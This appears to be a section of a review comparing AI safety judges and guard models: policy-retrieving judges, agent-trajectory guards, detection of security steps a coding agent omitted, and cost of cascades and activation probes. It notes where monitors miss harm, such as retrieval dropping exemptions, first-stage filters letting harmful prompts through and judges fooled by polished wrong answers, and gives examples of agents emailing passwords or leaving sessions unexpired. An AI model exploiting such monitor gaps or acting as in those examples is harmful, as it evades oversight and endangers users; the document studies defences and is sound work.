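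The researchers tested CourtGuard on an unfamiliar kind of rule by replacing its safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and giving it 100 edits to judge. Using gpt-oss-20b, CourtGuard classified 90% correctly. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also scored 90%, and the untuned model with an ordinary prompt scored 86%. All three could apply the policy, but a difference of four edits could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show which was best.

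A set of replies to jailbreaks gives a better idea of what the policy text contributes. Three people labelled the replies according to a published safety policy from MLCommons, an industry group. When gpt-oss-20b, a general model, reasoned without that policy, it was 78.8% accurate. It reached 91.8% in CourtGuard, which used retrieval to give it the policy and ran one round of debate. A version fine-tuned for policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was almost equally accurate, at 91.9%, with a prompt that followed the same policy.

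CourtGuard's score may depend less on its debate than on the policy documents it uses. On JailJudge, a set of labelled jailbreak replies, it scored 84.0% with only the MLCommons policy, compared with 81.7% for a judge without retrieval. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised its score to 88.7%. With Llama-3-70B instead of gpt-oss-20b, debate over the MLCommons policy alone scored slightly below the judge without retrieval.

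CourtGuard has a weakness when one rule modifies another. Suppose an operator forbids specific drug doses on one page of a policy and exempts hospital staff on another. A reply about paracetamol could resemble the first passage much more than the second, so the system might retrieve the prohibition without the exemption. The debaters would then reason correctly from an incomplete policy. The vandalism test used a short policy, so it could not show how often this happens with a long one.

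In another test, CourtGuard judged 33 cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with its reasoning and verdict in 31 of them (93.9%). The expert reviewed the system's verdicts rather than judging the cases independently, which probably made agreement more likely.

### Choosing a policy for an agent's actions

Judging an AI agent is harder because the evidence is spread over a long record of its actions and their results. An agent might read a file of passwords because its task requires it, then email the passwords to an outside contractor several steps later. Neither action is necessarily wrong on its own, so the judge has to know whether the user authorised sending the passwords to that contractor.

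The judge also needs to find the relevant policy. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to do this from a library of policies. It reads a short description of each policy, then selects up to five and receives their full text. In the password example, it selects a policy on external messages, which requires explicit confirmation before an agent sends anyone credentials. The guard then explains its verdict and labels the record safe or unsafe.

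The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on over 20,000 synthetic records. They shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added irrelevant ones, so the model couldn't do well by memorising a policy's number or position.

They tested it on 7,369 records from six benchmarks. The table gives F1 in percent for detecting unsafe records. It includes ATBench and ASSEBench, which have similar numbers of safe and unsafe records. The row for a judge that flags every record as unsafe is calculated from the published counts.

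| Judge | Type | Average of six | ATBench | ASSEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | Guard | 88.2 | 99.4 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 84.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 83.1 | 96.8 | 76.3 |
| Flags everything | – | 79.8 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Guard | 79.7 | 87.9 | 82.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Guard | 76.5 | 89.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, RePolicy's base | General | 58.5 | 75.8 | 61.7 |
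| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 42.2 | 50.1 | 39.1 |

The average is a poor measure of judgment. One of the six benchmarks, AgentHazard, contains only unsafe records, and two others contain far more unsafe records than safe ones. F1 gives no direct credit for passing safe records, so a judge that flagged every record would have a higher average than every guard except RePolicy. The two balanced benchmarks are more informative, and RePolicy leads on both. Without AgentHazard, RePolicy's average would be 85.9%, compared with 82.3% for both Claude and GPT-5.4.

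The general models were also at a disadvantage because Jiang and colleagues gave them a general safety instruction but not the policy library. RePolicy's lead therefore doesn't show that it would apply the same policies better than Claude. DynaGuard also had the library but scored 12 points lower than RePolicy, so access alone isn't enough to match RePolicy's score.

Training made the model a much better judge of agents than Qwen3-4B, but most of the gain probably didn't come from learning to choose policies. A version trained without the selection step still averaged 85.8%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 87.0%, and on one benchmark it beat the final model by 9 points.

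Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which the guard retrieved the correct policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%, while the average number of policies it retrieved rose from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward counted any selection that included the right policy as correct and didn't penalize extra ones, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more policies. The researchers wrote the policy library to fit the training records, so the six benchmarks test whether RePolicy can judge new records but provide little evidence about whether it can apply new policies.

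### Safety steps that the agent never took

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" feature to a website. The feature worked, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could remain usable indefinitely. None of the actions in the record was forbidden. To find the fault, a judge has to infer that the task required an expiry check and notice that it is missing.

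Feng and colleagues call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. They built a benchmark of 240 records from coding agents, half of which contain at least one unfulfilled obligation. GPT-5.6-Sol made the first labels, and two software engineers corrected them. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40,000 synthetic records to create ObligationGuard. All figures in the table are percentages.

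| Judge | Type | Obligations found | Complete list correct | Records with none passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObligationGuard | Guard | 57.5 | 21.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 49.0 | 9.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General | 47.8 | 9.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ObligationGuard's base | General | 15.3 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard | 5.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Guard | 1.8 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
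| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The existing guards found almost none of these obligations. AgentDoG 1.5, which was trained to judge agents and averaged 77.7% in Jiang and colleagues' tests, found fewer than 2%. Skill at recognising harmful actions evidently doesn't carry over to noticing when a required action is missing. Qwen3Guard also did worse than the general Qwen model of the same size, as one would expect if training on fixed categories had narrowed it. The Llama comparison shows no such loss, because the general Llama model of the same size found only 0.6% to begin with.

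Fine-tuning on the right task had the opposite effect. It nearly quadrupled the share of obligations that Qwen3-8B found and reduced false alarms. The same data raised the Llama model's share from 0.6% to 49.9%. The quality of the synthetic data also mattered. ObligationGuard's training records came from plans that specified in advance which steps the agent would leave undone. When GPT-5.6-Sol generated the same number of records without such plans, a guard trained on them found 45.4% of obligations and gave a complete list in only 8.3% of cases.

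ObligationGuard may lead the general models partly because it learned the conventions used to label and grade the benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol generated ObligationGuard's training data, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged whether each answer matched them. The engineers' corrections limit this problem, and GPT-5.6-Sol itself found fewer than half of the obligations. But ObligationGuard was still trained on 40,000 examples of how GPT-5.6-Sol describes an obligation, while the prompted models were given no such examples.

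Long records were difficult even for the strong general models. On average, five of these models found 42.8% of obligations when at most four actions followed the first obligation, but only 25.5% when more than sixteen did. They found 58.3% in records with one obligation and 23.6% in records with five. As with SafePyramid's rules, models found individual problems more reliably than complete sets of problems.

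Feng and colleagues then used the judges to advise a working agent on 186 coding tasks. When the agent tried to finish, it received the judge's list of missing steps and could continue working. Without advice, 6.5% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. Asking the agent to check its own work raised this to 8.1%, advice from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4% (23 tasks), and advice from ObligationGuard to 15.1% (28 tasks). A difference of five tasks is too small to show that the specialised judge gives better advice than Claude, but both clearly helped more than the agent's own check.

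## How do speed and cost change the choice, and can the two be combined?

The best guard and the best general models detect plainly harmful requests about equally well, so the choice between them may depend on speed and price. Waibl and colleagues measured speed and price in BELLS-O by sending each system 1,400 short requests, one at a time. The table scales their figures to a million prompts a day.

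| Judge | Type | Seconds per prompt | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one prompt at a time | Guard | 0.19 | 129 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, batches of 512 | Guard | – | 4 |
| X-Guard, one prompt at a time | Guard | 1.44 | 957 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 0.43 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 0.72 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | General | 1.04 | 493 |

On content moderation, the median guard was about five times as fast as the median general model. Part of that gap is network time, which the timings include for models accessed through an online service but not for those run on the researchers' own machines. Among models accessed online, guards were about three times as fast. These runs used minimal reasoning, and a general model that reasoned through a policy would take longer and cost more.

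The delay matters most when the user has to wait for the verdict. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the chatbot doesn't wait for the check to finish. OpenAI can intervene if the check finds a problem, but the user may see some harmful text before then.

### Price depends on how the model runs

Qwen3Guard costs 30 times less in the second row than in the first. In the first, it handles one prompt at a time on its own H100, a processor that rents for $2.39 an hour. In the second, it handles 512 prompts at once on an older A100, which rents for $1.50 an hour. Across ten guards and two tests, the same change cut costs by a median factor of 26 (range 3 to 158). Waibl and colleagues can't separate the effect of batching from that of the cheaper but slower processor.

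Online services already batch requests from many customers, and their prices reflect this, so the table's $129 for Qwen3Guard and $64 for gpt-oss-120b don't show which model needs less computation. The type of model doesn't determine the price either. X-Guard, a specialised guard, costs almost twice as much as GPT-5.2 when it handles one prompt at a time, but about $10 a day in batches. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard costs half as much per token as gpt-oss-120b but more per day, at about $79, so it must have used more tokens, probably for reasoning.

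The $4 figure is too low for a live filter. It assumes batches of 512 prompts, but at a million prompts a day, or about 12 a second, each batch would take 44 seconds to fill and about five more to process. The figure also leaves out idle time. The A100 would be busy for less than three hours a day, but renting it for all 24 costs $36, which is a more realistic daily cost if one A100 can keep up with the traffic using smaller batches.

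An in-context policy raises the cost because the judge has to process it on every call. A 2,000-token policy would add $3,500 a day at GPT-5.2's list price and $300 at gpt-oss-120b's, though providers that cache repeated text may charge less. A guard that learned its policy in training avoids this cost, but gpt-oss-safeguard does not, because it takes the operator's policy as input.

Checking every chatbot exchange with a frontier model can add about 22% to the cost at GPT-5.2's list prices, although Mariaccia and colleagues accept "to some extent" the objection that it doubles the cost. Reading a 500-token question and writing a 500-token reply costs about 0.79 cents. A second copy that reads both and outputs one label adds only 0.18 cents, because tokens that the model reads cost an eighth as much as tokens it writes. If the second copy also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning, the total would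 slightly more than double.

### Labels, retraining and rechecking

A specialised judge also needs training data before it can be deployed. OpenAI says that developers of traditional classifiers curate thousands of examples by hand, which can be slow and expensive. The expense can be worthwhile, because OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy.

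Suppose a developer buys 20,000 labels at 50 cents each, for $10,000, and runs the resulting guard for $36 a day. The guard recovers the cost of its labels in 22 days if it replaces GPT-5.2, which costs $493 a day, but takes almost a year if it replaces gpt-oss-120b, which costs $64 a day. If the policy changes every few months and each change requires a new set of labels, the guard never becomes cheaper than gpt-oss-120b. A new chatbot can also make retraining necessary, since judges tend to be less accurate on answers from newer models.

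Prompted models also need maintenance, because a provider can change a hosted system without telling its customers. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points under the same model name, and they couldn't identify the cause. The hosted guard Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless requests, up from 16.0%, probably because of an update. The scoring and test settings had also changed between the runs, so these differences may not come entirely from the providers. An operator who runs a model on its own hardware controls when the weights change but must still watch the settings, since explicitly setting the temperature to zero lowered ShieldGemma's detection rate by 6.5 points.

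### The cost of false alarms

Human review can cost far more than the judge. The table applies the BELLS-O rates for two inexpensive general models to the million daily prompts, assuming that 1,000 of them are harmful and that a person spends one minute on each flagged prompt.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.3% | 1.7% |
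| Harmful prompts flagged | 935 | 929 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2,997 | 16,983 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 24% | 5% |
| Hours of review per day | 66 | 299 |

The two models catch almost the same number of harmful prompts. Choosing Ministral saves $35 a day in computing but adds 233 hours of review. Blocking flagged prompts automatically removes the cost of review, but leaves about 14,000 more harmless requests unanswered each day.

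These totals are much less certain than they look, because BELLS-O measured false positives on only 300 harmless requests. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b's false-positive rate is 0.1% to 1.9%, or 1,000 to 19,000 false alarms a day. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the requests, but its upper limit is still 1.3%, or 13,000 a day. A tester would need about 3,800 harmless prompts without a single false alarm to lower that limit to 0.1%. The prompts should come from the operator's own traffic, which may include questions like the nurse's.

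### How a cascade saves money

In a cascade, a cheap judge sees everything and passes selected cases to a costlier one. In the simplest version it passes on whatever it flags, and the second judge makes the final decision. Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful. The first judge costs c₁ per prompt, detects a share d₁ of harmful prompts and flags a share f₁ of harmless ones. For the second judge, c₂, d₂ and f₂ are the same quantities, with d₂ and f₂ measured only on prompts that the first judge flags. Then

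share passed on: e = πd₁ + (1 − π)f₁

expected cost per prompt: c₁ + e c₂

overall detection rate: d₁d₂

overall false-positive rate: f₁f₂

Suppose an operator sets Qwen3Guard's threshold low, so that it catches 98% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. It passes the flagged prompts, 5.1% of traffic, to GPT-5.2, which catches 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and flags 2% of the harmless ones. At the prices above, the cascade costs $129 + 0.051 × $493, or $154 a day, less than a third of the cost of GPT-5.2 alone. The average wait is about 0.24 seconds, although the prompts passed on take more than a second.

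This cascade catches 931 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and raises 999 false alarms. The first judge misses 20 harmful prompts and the second misses 49. A better second judge could catch some of the 49 but none of the 20, because those never reach it. The first judge should therefore err on the side of flagging. Sending 20% of traffic to the second judge would still cost only $228 a day.

Published detection rates are a poor substitute for d₂ and f₂. The prompts that a first judge wrongly flags often sound dangerous, and a second judge may make the same mistake, so the two judges have to be tested together. AdaGuard applies a similar idea within one model by reasoning about only some policies.

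### Small filters in front of large judges

OpenAI uses cascades for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then classifies it using a detailed taxonomy. Any relevant message the small classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. Recognising that a message is about biology is easier than deciding whether it breaks a rule. It also depends less on the exact policy, so OpenAI can revise its rules for Safety Reasoner without necessarily retraining the small classifiers.

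Even with this filtering, the second stage can use a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are guards trained on synthetic examples. Models generate these examples from a constitution, a written set of rules defining harmful and harmless content. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only about 19 conversations.

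*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first uses separate classifiers for the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The second uses one classifier that reads the reply together with the message, and the other two are cascades.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
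|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first cascade follows the cost formula closely. Its small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 of the larger classifier's cost, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. When a cascade passes on so little traffic, reducing the cost of the first stage saves more than reducing the cost of the second. Only part of the saving in the table comes from the cascade, because a newer and better-optimised version of the larger classifier had already cut the cost by a factor of three on its own.

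The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations, so the probe's arithmetic is the only extra computation. For a 27-billion-weight Gemma model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-weight classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe in Anthropic's system passed 5.5% of traffic to a classifier for checking, and that classifier accounted for nearly all the remaining computation.

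A probe raises more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers do, but this matters less when the probe only decides what to send to a classifier. Anthropic's system also combines the two in its final score, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, because they tend to make different mistakes. In Anthropic's own red-teaming, this system was no easier to defeat than the others, though it uses less compute.

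Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement looks much smaller in their own table, where the older design with separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of exchanges and the first cascade refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The cost reduction is more impressive. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot, the final system would add less than 1%.

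An operator can use such a probe only with access to the chatbot's activations, which the usual online services don't provide. Each probe also fits one particular model, so the operator must train a new one when the chatbot changes. Retraining takes little work if the labelled examples already exist. Anthropic's probe stopped improving after about a quarter of its training set.

### Passing on uncertain verdicts

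A cascade for judging quality usually can't pass on "flags", because the first judge is choosing between two answers. It can instead pass on the cases where it is least confident. If a₁ is the first judge's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and a₂ is the second judge's accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy is

(1 − e)a₁ + e a₂

In a preprint of their study of fine-tuned judges, Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement with JudgeLM and Auto-J. They measured a judge's uncertainty by the average entropy of its token probabilities,

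H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where T is the number of tokens in the judge's output and v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The researchers subtracted the base model's entropy on the same output to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, then sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

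| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM, then GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J alone | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J, then GPT-4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe the cascade as equal to GPT-4 at half the fee. This is close but slightly overstates the cascade's accuracy, since the two cascades average 1.4 and 1.7 points less than GPT-4. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have produced averages of about 74%, so choosing cases by confidence added roughly three points. Subtracting the base model's entropy made little consistent difference.

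A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger judge alone. On JudgeLM's own test, JudgeLM was right on 88.7% of the cases where it was more confident. The published figures imply that GPT-4 was right on 80.4% of the others, which gives the cascade an overall accuracy of 84.5%, just above GPT-4 alone. JudgeLM was trained on similar data, so this advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar material.

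Li and colleagues found larger savings with Jev, the commercial decision model, as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second. They fixed the confidence threshold before testing on 1,610 new pairs of answers. Jev passed 31% of the pairs to GPT-6, and the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In a live test on 510 of the pairs, the median response took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6.

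The saving shrinks when the first judge is weak. On two new sets of questions with correct answers, Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. Its thresholds were set using 100 labelled pairs from each set. With so few labels, picking the threshold that looks best carries about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Accepting a threshold only if a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy is good enough cuts that risk to about 5%, and using a separate threshold for each kind of work cuts it below 1%.

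### When confidence is a poor guide

A cascade saves little or nothing if its first judge is rarely confident enough to decide a case. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open decision model, CLM, that agreed with a stronger judge on only 34% to 66% of items, depending on the benchmark. To meet a preset accuracy target, the cascade had to send 92% to 100% of cases to the stronger judge. An operator would then pay for both judges and get almost entirely the stronger judge's verdicts. Only one benchmark produced a usable threshold, and on the others that threshold let CLM decide almost no cases.

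Confident mistakes are more dangerous because the cascade accepts them without further checking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that elaborately written wrong answers misled Jev, and that its confidence wasn't reliably low when it made these errors. The fine-tuned judges in Huang and colleagues' study also tended to be misled by polished wrong answers, so their confidence may be unreliable on such answers too.

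A change of policy could cause the same problem. Martin and Roger's classifier kept answering its old question when the prompt contained a new one about familiar conversations. Because the conversations were familiar, the classifier might be as confident as before, and the cascade would then keep its wrong answers. None of these studies tested a cascade in this situation.

An operator can look for the first judge's confident mistakes by sending a random sample of its accepted cases to the second judge. In the cascade with Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2, checking 1% of the prompts that the guard passes as safe would cost about $5 a day. The sample would include one of the 20 daily misses only about every five days. A policy change that the guard ignores would show up much sooner. If 1% of the prompts it passes broke the new rule, the first day's sample would contain about 95 of them.
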